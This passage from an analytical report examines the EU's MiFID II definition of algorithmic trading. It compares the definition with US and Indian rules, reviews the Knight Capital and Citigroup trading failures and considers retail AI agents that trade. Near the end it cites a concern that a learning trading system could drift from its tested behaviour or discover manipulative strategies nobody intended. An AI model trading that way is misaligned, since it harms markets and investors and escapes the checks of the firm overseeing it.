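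The exclusion for software that only alerts a trader is narrow. The briefing's examples of determining parameters include analysing market data to decide whether and how to trade, and machine-learning strategies that influence how parameters are set but execute nothing themselves. So a program that only marks a share as cheap on a trader's screen is excluded, but it falls under the definition if it sends the same signal to an execution algorithm.

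An intermediate case is a program that marks the share as cheap, recommends buying 5,000 and fills in the order form for the trader to submit. Whether this counts as algorithmic trading depends on whether the trader really reconsidered the number, as it does when a trader copies an order from a screen. ESMA's test works well for a trader's approval of an order but less well for a suggestion that people nearly always accept.

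### Counting algorithms and noticing when they change

A supervisor can use the directive's definition to determine whether a firm trades algorithmically, but not how many algorithms it has. This is a problem because many duties in RTS 6, such as testing and authorisation before deployment, apply to a particular algorithm or strategy. ESMA therefore had to define what counts as a single algorithm or strategy.

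ESMA defines an algorithm as any set of computer instructions that determines at least one order parameter on its own. This adds almost nothing to the test for algorithmic trading and requires no minimum complexity. ESMA spells it out because firms might otherwise under-report their systems, especially when an algorithm is embedded in a product they have bought. ESMA also infers from the rules that an algorithm must be testable and controllable. That is better understood as a requirement for firms than as part of the definition, since a program shouldn't fall out of scope just because nobody can control it.

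ESMA treats a strategy as the logic by which one or more algorithms pursue a particular objective, such as market making, without a person directing them. Firms could count too few strategies or too many. A firm that uses the same quoting logic for 500 shares on four venues could report one strategy and test it once, or report 2,000 and overwhelm its supervisor with paperwork. ESMA saw the potential for both problems, including firms "claiming thousands of strategies", and notes that supervisors also need to trace disorderly trading back to the strategy responsible.

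ESMA's definition requires each strategy to produce observable trading behaviour and to be distinguishable from the others. But it allows an objective to be specific to an instrument, a venue or certain market conditions. The firm with 500 shares could still defend either count, though it would now have to explain how its strategies differ.

RTS 6 requires new tests after a substantial update and a record of every material change, but does not specify how large a change must be to count. ESMA treats the two terms as equivalent and reads them broadly, to cover any modification that *may* alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. It says firms should consider retesting after changes such as new decision rules, a different way of slicing orders, a move into new instruments, altered kill-switch logic, a replacement data feed or the retraining of a machine-learning component.

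ESMA also warns about drift. If a firm recalibrates an algorithm slightly every week, no single adjustment may look material, but after a year the firm may be running a system it has never tested as a whole. A structural definition makes this easier to overlook because the system stays in the same legal category throughout. The firm therefore needs separate rules on versions and retesting.

### Who answers for someone else's algorithm

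Few firms write all their own trading software. When a firm buys an algorithm or outsources its operation, ESMA holds the firm "fully and solely responsible" under MiFID II and RTS 6. The vendor may know far more about how the product works, so the firm's contract must give it enough access to understand and test the product, and to show its regulator that it complies. The firm must also be able to monitor, suspend or end the trading without the vendor's consent.

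If a firm lacks the practical means to check everything, ESMA allows it to rely on the vendor's contractual commitment that the system meets the technical requirements, but the firm remains responsible. The firm must also help calibrate the pre-trade controls, so that the limits reflect the risk it is willing to take. If it outsources risk management, even to another company in the same group, somebody inside the firm must still help set those limits.

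Responsibility is harder to assign when one company's algorithm initiates an order and another company executes it. ESMA deems the executing company to be engaged in algorithmic trading. If both companies trade algorithmically, both have the full duties. If only one is an investment firm under MiFID II, as when a software company outside the EU supplies the algorithm, that firm is responsible. CMS finds it unclear how the rule for such chains would work in practice and whether ESMA meant it only for outsourced trading. The doubt is reasonable, because on a literal reading a broker could count as an algorithmic trader even if its staff execute a client's computer-generated orders by hand.

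Direct electronic access follows a similar pattern. The provider must ensure that its clients comply, and if a client is not an investment firm, the provider alone is responsible. It must apply its own pre-trade controls to the client's orders and may not let the client adjust them.

All these rules rely on a regulated firm between the algorithm and the venue. Because a licensed party must send or sponsor every order, the law can hold that party responsible and leave it to recover its losses from the vendor by contract. AI agents that book travel or edit databases usually act without such an intermediary. A law that copied the definition without requiring one would identify the systems it covers but not who is responsible for them.

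### The US derivatives regulator's attempt

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US derivatives markets, tried to write a similar definition. Before it published a draft, FIA and the exchange operator CME told it that a definition was unnecessary because the industry already understood automated orders as those generated or routed without human intervention. But that phrase doesn't settle whether an order that a computer composes and a person approves involves human intervention, which ESMA later had to decide.

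Under the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), known as Regulation AT, trading would be algorithmic if a computer algorithm or system made any determination about an order that went electronically to a US futures exchange. The CFTC listed eleven examples of such determinations, including the product, the venue, the type of order, its sequence relative to other orders and its division into smaller pieces. Human involvement would take an order out of scope only if a natural person had manually entered every parameter into the trading system and no computer had any further discretion. The CFTC explained that the risks remain when a person's involvement is more limited. ESMA took much the same position on a trader's approval a decade later, but had to infer it from a vaguer definition.

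The two tests still differ, because the CFTC looked at who enters the parameters and ESMA looks at who determines them. The CFTC said expressly that if a model composed a complete order and a trader entered it by hand, this would not be algorithmic trading. An inspector can check who typed an order far more easily than who decided its price. But a firm could escape the rules by having staff type in orders that an algorithm generates. The CFTC recognized this gap and asked for comments on extending the definition to cover such orders.

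It also disagreed with the EU about routers, arguing that a system that only chooses a venue can disrupt a market as badly as any other. It cited the faulty router that had cost the broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. It added that firms with automated routers probably automate other parameters too, and that exempting one kind of system would complicate the rules. The definition excluded programs that only alert a trader, as the EU's does, and automatic risk checks on an otherwise manual order.

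The table compares the results. The last column applies the principles that the CFTC adopted instead, described below.

| Set-up | MiFID II as ESMA reads it | Regulation AT as proposed | US principles of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trader clicks to approve an order that a computer composed | Algorithmic | Algorithmic | Covered |
| A trader retypes the whole of that order by hand | Probably algorithmic | Not algorithmic | Covered |
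| A program chooses only the venue | Not algorithmic | Algorithmic | Covered |
| A program alerts a trader, who composes and enters the order | Not algorithmic | Not algorithmic | Covered |

The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016) revised the proposal a year later. It cut the levels at which pre-trade controls would apply from three to two, and changed the provisions on registration and access to source code. According to the law firm Skadden (2016), it did not change the definition of algorithmic trading.

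The CFTC withdrew its proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) in 2020, by three votes to two. The proposal failed mostly because of the duties it attached to the definition. CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) counts 100 comment letters: 54 on the first version, 19 after a public meeting and 27 on the revision. Commenters opposed overlapping controls, the registration of trading firms that held no customer money, and rules they considered too prescriptive. They also objected that the regulator could demand a firm's source code without a subpoena. The Commission specifically rejected registration, compulsory disclosure of code and detailed prescriptive controls. It did not list the breadth of the definition among its reasons.

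Heath Tarbert, the CFTC's chairman, criticized the idea behind the definition, writing that Regulation AT had assumed automated trading to be inherently riskier than other electronic trading. People also disrupt electronic markets, for instance by typing an extra zero into an order. Tarbert also objected that a list of controls drawn up in 2015 would have stayed the same while trading volumes and computing power grew.

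The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) replaced the project with rules for exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and notify the CFTC of significant disruptions. The CFTC judges whether the exchange's measures are reasonable. Since 96% of trading on these markets was already electronic, the approach avoids nearly every boundary dispute in the table, and the regulator no longer has to determine who or what set the price of an order. But the approach does not impose specific duties on the firms that run the algorithms, and how much it requires of exchanges depends largely on what the CFTC later accepts as reasonable.

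Brian Quintenz, a commissioner who supported the principles when the CFTC proposed them, said that they merely codified what exchanges already did. Rostin Behnam, who voted against them, objected to this lack of change. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rostin Behnam Regarding Electronic Trading Risk Principles*, he wrote that the proposal had not amounted to meaningful policy and that the final rule changed only one word of it.

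### Predictive analytics in the US and retail algorithms in India

In July 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, proposed a rule on predictive data analytics that departed much further from MiFID II. The SEC was concerned that brokers and investment advisers might use technology to steer customers towards choices that profited the firm. The rule would have required firms to identify such conflicts of interest and eliminate or neutralise their effect. It would have applied when a firm used a "covered technology", which included any algorithm, model or similar process that optimises for, predicts, guides, forecasts or directs investment-related behaviour or outcomes.

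Critics called this vague and almost unlimited. Industry groups objected that it could reach ordinary spreadsheets and financial calculators. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with others.

MiFID II's definition also covers very simple programs, so breadth alone does not explain the difference. The MiFID II test applies to an order, which everyone can identify and which has a price, a quantity and a time. An official can check what set each one. "Investment-related behaviour" has no such parts, and a process can guide it without deciding anything. The verb "guides" would also have brought in the advisory software that both ESMA and the CFTC left out. Covering advice made sense for the SEC's purpose, since a conflict of interest can do harm through advice, but it removed the most natural limit on the definition's scope.

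The Securities and Exchange Board of India issued rules in February 2025 for retail investors, who had begun to trade automatically through their brokers' programming interfaces, often with algorithms bought from outside vendors. Investors who write their own algorithms have to register them with the exchange, through their broker, only if they exceed ten orders per second, a threshold set by the exchanges.

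This is a numerical structural test, like the EU's message rate for high-frequency trading, but its limit applies to each second, so it catches intense bursts that the EU's daily average can miss. It also exempts the hobbyist whose program sends two orders a week, whereas the MiFID II definition has no minimum. But a slow program can still place a single ruinous order, and a test based on order rate doesn't detect that risk.

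India also classifies vendor-supplied algorithms by whether the user can know their logic. An algorithm is a "white box" if its logic is disclosed and the user could replicate it. If the logic is hidden, it is a "black box", and its provider must register as a research analyst and keep a research report on it. Even a two-line rule is a black box if its vendor keeps it secret. The distinction matters because the buyer of a secret algorithm is in effect relying on somebody else's investment advice, which is less of a problem between professionals. A language model would be awkward to classify as a white box even if its developer published everything about it, because the user still could not work out from its files what it would do next.

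### What moved the boundary

As technology changed, the EU definition came under strain mainly at its exclusions. Routers gained order-management functions, alerts became signals for other programs, and some firms had a trader approve orders that a computer had composed. ESMA could deal with these developments by asking again whether software had determined a parameter. It needed a change in the directive only when it wanted to cover internalisers' off-venue quotes. This supports the structural approach, although the evidence comes from non-binding guidance by a supervisor with an interest in reading the definition widely.

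Regulators' statements point to different conclusions about whether the definition made markets safer. Many respondents to ESMA's 2021 review pointed out that EU markets had performed well in the turbulence after the outbreak of Covid-19, and took this as a sign that the MiFID II requirements were adequate. In a 2020 statement explaining why the CFTC was dropping Regulation AT, Tarbert observed that electronic markets in the US had stayed open and functioned smoothly through the same lockdowns. The US had no legal definition of algorithmic trading in force at the time, and none of the detailed duties that the EU attaches to its definition.

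## What trading failures and market data show about the definition

Trading failures are more informative than calm markets about what the definition needs to cover, because regulators reconstruct them minute by minute. A reconstruction can show how a small error becomes a large loss, but measuring how common such errors are, or how much trading a given definition covers, requires market data.

### Knight Capital: an old function without its counter

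On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker involved in about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the error to obsolete code in Knight's order router.

The router, called SMARS, received parent orders from the rest of Knight's trading system and sent child orders to trading venues, depending on how many shares were available there. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had added up the shares traded and stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the code without testing whether Power Peg would still work.

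In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the router's eight servers, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a colleague to check. When the programme began, orders with the flag activated Power Peg on that server, and the counter no longer stopped it. Power Peg generated about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, an average of nearly 19,000 per order. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading in each.

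MiFID II did not exist in 2012 and Knight was trading in the US, but SMARS would fairly clearly have fallen within the definition. It was more than a pure router because it determined how many child orders to send and when.

This makes Knight a weaker example than the CFTC supposed when it cited the case as a reason to include pure routers too. Still, a pure router could fail in much the same way, by sending one finished order a thousand times. The EU definition would exclude such a router until it failed, because the exclusion depends on what a system is used for, and nobody uses a router to duplicate orders.

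The sophistication of Knight's strategy made no difference, because the failure came from a missing counter. The router's millions of orders might not even have put Knight in MiFID II's high-frequency tier, because messages sent for clients generally don't count towards the message rate.

Knight had controls, but they were in the wrong places. The trades averaged about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would probably have let them through. A price cap did not apply to the 212 orders because they arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. Knight needed a check on the total, such as comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it. RTS 6 now requires a throttle on repeated executions, which directly addresses this kind of failure.

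The unexplained shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could stop orders. Staff had to watch its main risk monitor, which produced no automatic alerts and did not display the limits. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg. Nobody acted on them, partly because Knight had not designed such messages as alerts.

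Knight's loss does not prove that the US needed a definition of algorithmic trading, because an existing rule already covered the firm's router. The rule, in force since July 2011, required brokers with market access to have controls against erroneous orders. It applied because Knight had market access, so the SEC did not have to decide whether the router was algorithmic. Knight had failed to comply, and it paid $12 million to settle the charges in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

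### Citigroup: an algorithm that worked as intended

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London set out to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million as a hedge, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). The tool that the trader might have used to build the basket was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the order management system, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the value in dollars. The software created orders worth $444 billion across 349 stocks.

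A second fault hid the mistake. The trader checked the basket's size in a field that should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price, about $7,684. Because a data feed was down, the system used a price of minus 1 and displayed minus 58,000,000, which looked like the expected $58 million sale.

The system then showed 711 warnings in a single pop-up, with only the first 18 lines visible. Some were for hard blocks, but most were soft warnings, and the trader overrode all of the soft ones without scrolling down. A final pop-up gave the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK", which sent the orders to an execution algorithm that splits them up over the day to trade near the volume-weighted average price.

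| What happened to the orders | Number of shares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped some orders before execution | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system rejected others on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls suspended others during execution | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control stopped the rest | 42 | $24.6 billion |

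The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares on exchanges in 13 countries before the trader cancelled the orders, 14 minutes after placing them. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The trader had chosen what to sell and, by mistake, how much, but the algorithm determined the timing and quantity of each slice. That is enough to make the trading algorithmic, and regulators treated it as such. The FCA reproduced the MiFID II definition in its notice and found a breach of the UK rule on algorithmic trading systems. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of the largest UK banks and investment firms, imposed its own fine. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, describes this as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic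 trading rules.

Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, also fined Citigroup's German company. BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024) describes the company as "an investment firm engaged in algorithmic trading" that lacked effective limits and controls against erroneous orders. Markets Media's *German regulator fines Citi for fat finger trades* (2024) reports that the company had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithmic trading to London but remained responsible for it.

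Again, the failure did not require a sophisticated algorithm, since splitting an order over a day is one of the most ordinary uses of an algorithm. This one also performed as Citigroup expected. Its slow schedule limited the damage, because it had offered only a small part of the order to the market when the trader cancelled.

The most important missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the London desk had none. Citigroup also had a hard block on orders above 95% of a share's average daily volume, but only for orders that bypassed its execution algorithms. The FCA found that either block would have cancelled the whole basket. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not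 reviewed it since.

These findings show that once a firm is in scope, its duties extend beyond the algorithm itself. The error occurred in the order management system, before the algorithm received anything, and most of the missing blocks belonged there. Both UK regulators expect firms to have controls in any system that can send instructions to an algorithmic one. Duties confined to the algorithm would not have covered the best place to stop the order.

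### People as a source of error and as a safeguard

In the Citigroup case, the same trader made the mistake, approved it and discovered it. At 09:07 the trader noticed that a risk system showed a large and growing short position where there should have been a long one, and cancelled the orders after several attempts. One monitoring desk, covering for colleagues on leave, did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another monitoring team's system filtered out most of the alerts, and the team raised the problem by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

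The final pop-up is the best evidence here on whether human approval should take a system out of scope. It displayed the correct total, which was more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader still approved it. ESMA's view that a trader's sign-off does not make trading manual therefore looks sensible. But a single failure can't show how often approval works, because regulators don't publish enforcement notices about mistakes that traders catch in time.

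An earlier incident shows that people can also cause harm when they work around a control. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a client's request to Citigroup in May 2018 to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The two trades should have cancelled out, but the exchange rejected the buy order because it exceeded the limit for a single order. Staff split it in two and sent an order to buy 2 million shares to the closing auction with no price limit. They did not send the rest of the purchase or the matching sale before the auction closed. The purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

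The Citigroup cases give some support to Heath Tarbert's objection that people disrupt electronic markets too. If the trader had typed a smaller but still ruinous order directly into an exchange, the error would still have been human, but the EU's detailed algorithmic trading duties would not have applied to it. Automation did extend the reach of the 2022 error, since no trader could have sold 283 different shares in 14 minutes by hand.

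Knight's software multiplied sensible customer orders, while Citigroup's correctly carried out an absurd one. In both cases a program turned a few instructions into a very large number of trades before anyone understood what was happening. A definition based on automation covers both systems, but one limited to advanced strategies would have excluded them. These two failures show that simple systems can do enough harm to need controls, though not that advanced systems are no more dangerous.

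### How the choice of definition changes the count

The clearest evidence on what a boundary includes concerns high-frequency trading. *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2014), a study for ESMA, examined 100 shares from nine EU countries in May 2013. It used data on about 10.5 million trades and 456 million messages from 12 trading venues, and measured high-frequency trading in two main ways.

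One method classified firms by their main business, using company websites, press articles, industry events and sometimes supervisors' advice. It identified 20 of 394 groups as high-frequency traders, and they accounted for 24% of the value traded. The other method counted all of a firm's trading in a share as high-frequency if the fastest tenth of its order changes and cancellations in that share took less than 100 milliseconds. High-frequency trading made up 43% of the value traded by this measure.

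Investment banks explain most of the gap. High-frequency trading is not their main business, but they met the behavioural test in enough shares to add 22 percentage points. High-frequency firms also traded some shares too slowly to meet that test, and this trading made up 5% of the total value. Only 19% of the value traded counted as high-frequency under both methods.

Bouveret and colleagues treat 24% as a lower bound and 43% as a likely upper bound because, they argue, the first figure leaves out fast trading by banks and the second includes some of the banks' slower trading for clients. On the Italian exchange, however, the method based on business gave the higher figure, 25%, compared with 20% for the method based on behaviour.

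The numerical limit mattered even more than the method. The study also tested message rates, including the limit the EU later adopted for its high-frequency tier, 2 messages per second in one share. If a participant exceeds the limit in any one share on a venue, the last column below counts all of that participant's trading in the sample on that venue.

| Messages per second in one share | Value traded, only the shares above the limit | Value traded, all the participant's trading on the venue |
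|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 13% |
| 1 | 15% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 63% |

At 2 messages per second, the test identified only 16 of the 181 exchange memberships held by high-frequency trading firms. These figures do not show what the final EU definition covers, because the study did not test the venue-wide limit of 4 messages per second, which would bring in more firms, or combine the message rate with the infrastructure and automation requirements, which would exclude some.

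Infrastructure alone would have been a poor test of high-frequency trading. Participants with co-located servers accounted for about 75% of the value traded, and many were banks or other firms that were not high-frequency traders. MiFID II avoids that problem by combining three characteristics, but the message limit still has a large effect on who qualifies.

The main definition of algorithmic trading has no such number, so these results do not apply to it directly. They are more relevant to proposals to define AI agents by, for example, the number of actions they take between human checks. A drafter who picked a number without data could easily cover several times as much activity as intended, or only a fraction of it.

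### Activity after MiFID II took effect

For its 2021 review, ESMA collected figures for 2018 and 2019 from 52 trading venues in 24 countries. High-frequency trading made up around 60% of the volume traded in shares. This figure and the 24% for 2013 come from different samples and methods, so they don't show that high-frequency trading more than doubled. On the behavioural measure, the 2013 figure was already 43%.

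The other markets looked very different. Bond trading was almost entirely non-algorithmic until mid-2019, but by the third quarter about 80% of it was algorithmic, with hardly any high-frequency trading. The abrupt change may partly reflect how venues classified or reported trades. In derivatives, around 70% of trades were non-algorithmic at the end of 2019. Yet ESMA noted in its 2020 consultation that algorithmic firms entered most of the orders, perhaps because market makers constantly update quotes that rarely lead to a trade. An official worried about overloaded systems would count orders and conclude that the derivatives market was mostly algorithmic, while one interested in who sets prices might count trades and conclude that it was mostly not.

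Counting firms is also difficult. By notifying their home regulators, 246 firms had identified themselves as algorithmic traders, 81 of them in Germany. This count is incomplete because clients who use a venue member's direct electronic access do not have to notify. The reported total of 911 notifications to the regulators of trading venues does not match the final country figures, which add up to 872. Between the consultation and the final report, ESMA reduced Germany's figure from 327 to 288 but left the total unchanged.

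### Evidence from Germany

Germany provides the closest thing to a test of a legal definition, because its high-frequency trading law took effect on 15 May 2013, in the middle of the month that Bouveret and colleagues studied. The law applied to firms that used low-latency infrastructure, let a system determine individual orders, and sent more than 2 messages per second or 75,000 a day.

The study compared trading in the two weeks on either side of that date and found no clear pattern. The high-frequency share of value on Deutsche Börse fell from 23% to 19% when measured by type of firm, but rose from 34% to 36% when measured by behaviour. Two weeks is also a very short period, and firms had known that the law was coming.

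The German rules later created a better source of data. The German derivatives exchange Eurex states on its page *High-frequency trading* that direct participants on the Frankfurt Stock Exchange have had to flag their trading algorithms since April 2014. Researchers could use these flags to identify which orders come from an algorithm without guessing, but they would still have to guess which of those algorithms are high-frequency.

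German research published in 2016 examined the effect of high-frequency traders on markets, not the effect of a legal definition. The Bundesbank (2016), Germany's central bank, found that high-frequency traders contributed considerably to liquidity in calm conditions. When volatility was high, however, those acting as market makers temporarily provided less liquidity in futures on German government bonds and on the DAX share index. Schlepper (2016), in *High-Frequency Trading in the Bund Futures Market*, found that such traders cancelled more orders than they submitted during unexpected volatility and after economic news. High-frequency trading also brought new information into prices faster, but added short-term fluctuations.

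The Bundesbank warned against a sweeping judgement because the effects depended heavily on strategy and market conditions. This limits the lesson of Knight and Citigroup to faulty or mistaken orders, where strategy hardly matters. Strategy matters a great deal when the danger is that market makers will withdraw.

None of this research isolates the effect of the definition. MiFID II introduced its definition and most of the related duties on the same day across the EU, so a fall in trading errors after January 2018 would not show whether the definition's breadth had made a difference. Researchers could compare firms just above and just below the message limit for high-frequency trading, but they would probably find little difference, because crossing the limit adds little to a firm's duties.

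ESMA's 2022 answer on order-management products might allow a better test, because it clarified who was in scope without changing the duties. If some firms began to apply the controls only then, researchers could compare their erroneous orders before and after with those of firms that had always complied. This would come closer to measuring the effect of a broader reading of the definition.

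## AI agents that place trades: does the definition still fit?

Knight's router and Citigroup's execution algorithm both followed rules people had written in advance. An AI agent can take a loosely worded goal and decide which orders to place. In 2026 retail brokers began to let such agents trade in customers' accounts, a use MiFID II's drafters did not have in mind.

### What brokers and trading firms use

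In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to customers' own AI agents. A customer puts money into a separate account and connects an agent to it through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools. The agent can trade only with the money in that account, and at launch it could trade only shares. The customer gets a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time.

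The customer also decides how much to supervise. According to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), a user can review what the agent is about to do or configure it to trade without confirmation. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* classes the account as self-directed, the same legal category as an account in which the customer picks every share. Robinhood also discloses that it does not control, supervise or audit the agents, and that the customer assumes all risk for the agents' orders.

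A Robinhood executive told Fortune (2026) that the first products were mainly for particularly tech-savvy users. Adoni (2026) reports in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* that by August, at least 50,000 of the platform's roughly 14 million active users had shown interest. Similar connections are available from ThinkMarkets, IG and eToro, and from MetaQuotes and Spotware, whose software many other brokers use. The chief executive of ThinkMarkets said that most people used its connection for analysis and research, but that the trading volume it generated was rising.

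Professional firms are more cautious. In the speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) cited evidence that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research. Azzutti (2026), in *AI Governance after MiFID II*, points to similar findings by ESMA but adds that supervisors have limited knowledge of what firms actually run. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects agents to work in the near term as supervised assistants and as execution tools with tight limits.

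Much of this professional use falls outside the definition of algorithmic trading, because an agent that only informs a trader does not set any order parameters. Retail agents involve smaller sums but are harder to classify.

### "Reduce my risk this week"

Suppose an EU broker offers a connection like Robinhood's. A customer has a portfolio worth €20,000, including 100 shares in a chip maker at €120 each. The customer tells a language-model agent to "reduce my risk this week" and lets it trade without confirmation.

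The agent lists the holdings and finds that one company makes up 60% of the portfolio. A news search shows that the company will publish its results on Thursday. The agent sells 30 shares on Monday for at least €119 each, sells another 30 on Wednesday, and puts €5,000 into a fund of short-term government bonds. The customer did not name a share, an amount, a price or a day.

Most of the definition is easy to apply to these trades:

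| Part of the definition | In the example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trading in financial instruments | The agent trades shares and fund units | Settled |
| A computer algorithm | A model and the software around it choose the orders | Little doubt |
| Automatically determines order parameters | The agent decides whether to trade, when, at what price and how much | Settled |
| Limited or no human intervention | The customer gives one instruction and approves nothing | Clear in ordinary language, but Article 18 raises a doubt |
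| Not used only for routing or processing | The agent composes the orders | Settled |

A language model probably counts as a "computer algorithm", though there is a small doubt because ESMA describes an algorithm as a computerised set of instructions or rules. The model's choices come from numbers learned from data, and nobody wrote a rule about chip makers. But ESMA's examples include strategies driven by machine learning, so it evidently doesn't require handwritten rules.

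Even if the customer had asked to see each order and clicked "approve", the trading would still be algorithmic under ESMA's reasoning about traders. Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer Adoni interviewed, likewise thinks the algorithmic trading rules could apply when an agent may determine an order's price, quantity, timing or type.

### Are the parameters "pre-determined"?

Under Article 18 of the European Commission's delegated regulation, human intervention counts as limited or absent when an automated system makes decisions "according to pre-determined parameters". An instruction to sell 30 shares if the price falls below €115 clearly supplies such parameters. The phrase is harder to apply to "Reduce my risk this week", which gives only a deadline and leaves the agent to infer the rest.

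A broker that wanted to stay out of scope could argue that the parameters must be specific enough for someone to check the decision against them. Nobody could have worked out the sale of 60 shares from the customer's five words, and the agent might have sold 40 on a second run. On this reading, Article 18 describes the rule-based programs that were common when the Commission adopted it in 2016.

The phrase would exclude nothing if a supervisor applied it to everything fixed before the agent started, including the customer's instruction, the available tools, the account balance and the model itself, because every program is fixed in some such sense before it runs. Engineers also call the learned numbers inside a model its parameters, though the drafters surely didn't mean those.

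One compromise is to treat the parameters as limits within which the system decides, such as a list of permitted shares or a maximum order size. This gives the phrase some meaning and fits RTS 6, which requires firms to set limits before they deploy an algorithm. But it would reward carelessness, because a customer who set no limits could fall outside a definition that covered a more careful customer.

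The purpose of Article 18 is a better guide than any of these readings. The article identifies systems in which people have little involvement. A person who gives an agent a vague goal is less involved than one who writes a fixed rule, so it would make little sense to treat the agent as having more human intervention. Even if Article 18 did not apply, the agent could still meet the plain words of the directive.

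ESMA's briefing also supports including the agent. Its description of an algorithm relies on Article 18 but leaves out the phrase about pre-determined parameters. Its examples of algorithmic trading include decisions to rebalance a portfolio on the basis of "pre-defined rules or market conditions", which suggests that pre-defined rules are not essential. The briefing also discusses AI that makes autonomous decisions "on the fly" as part of algorithmic trading. The agent is therefore probably in scope, although the briefing does not bind a court. The Commission could remove the doubt by deleting the phrase about pre-determined parameters from Article 18.

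### Who has the duties?

Article 17 imposes its duties on investment firms and on certain trading-venue members that do not need authorisation. A customer who invests personal savings through a broker is neither, so they don't have to notify a regulator, stress-test the agent or write an annual validation report, even if the trading is algorithmic.

The best argument for making the broker responsible is ESMA's guidance on chains of companies. Under that guidance, an investment firm, such as the broker, is responsible for orders it executes when someone else's algorithm initiated them. But ESMA's example is a software supplier outside the EU, not a retail customer, so the guidance may not apply here.

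The rules on direct electronic access would give a clearer answer, because a broker that provides such access is solely responsible for a client that is not an investment firm. However, a retail customer probably doesn't have direct electronic access, because with an ordinary retail connection the broker decides exactly when to enter orders.

How the broker handles the order also matters. If the broker's software splits the order or chooses when to release it, the broker is itself trading algorithmically. If the software only forwards the order, it looks like a pure router, and the argument depends on ESMA's guidance about chains. If the broker fills the order from its own book, the order never reaches a trading venue, and the Article 17 duties probably don't apply.

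The company that supplies the model is even harder to bring under MiFID. Ghetti, Novelli and colleagues observe in *Why Europe Needs a ‘MiFID III’ for the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that software developers fall entirely outside the MiFID framework. A supplier might need authorisation if it were providing an investment service itself. Under Article 9 of the delegated regulation, a personal recommendation is a recommendation to buy or sell a particular instrument, presented as suitable for the person or based on that person's circumstances. "Sell 60 of your 100 shares" could qualify. An agent that trades without asking is closer to a portfolio manager than to an adviser, but it is unclear whether a company provides portfolio management merely because a customer uses its general-purpose model this way. Azzutti reports that ESMA leaves responsibility for automated advice with the authorised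 firm, but that doesn't settle who is responsible if no authorised firm is giving the advice.

For now, brokers deal with the problem by contract. Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for checking that the agent works as intended, which few customers could do to the standard of RTS 6. A similar contract in the EU could settle who pays for a loss, but ESMA holds that firms cannot transfer their regulatory responsibility.

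There is little official guidance on retail agents. Adoni called ESMA's February briefing the clearest direction in the EU so far, but thought ESMA had not yet properly dealt with agentic trading. ESMA has said it may update the briefing. The FCA's Mills Review, published in July, discusses agentic AI without directly addressing agents that trade. India's rules cover retail algorithms, but an agent that places three orders in a week is far below the rate at which customers must register their own programs.

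### Azzutti's critique and ESMA's partial answer

Bringing an agent within the definition helps only if the resulting duties suit it. Azzutti calls MiFID II "functionally enabling yet normatively silent" on AI. The directive covers AI because it regulates activities regardless of the technology used, but it barely addresses AI's particular risks. Article 17 is a partial exception because it sets specific rules for automated trading. Azzutti argues that even these rules assume a stable system whose behaviour a firm can check in advance.

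A system that keeps learning from live data can move away from the behaviour the firm tested before deployment, without any single change being large enough to count as a substantial update and trigger new tests under RTS 6. The firm may also be unable to describe the strategy to its regulator because its developers don't understand it. And a system that learns by trial and error might discover a manipulative strategy that nobody intended. EU law can treat this as market manipulation without proof of intent, but Azzutti thinks the rules still presume a human decision-maker.

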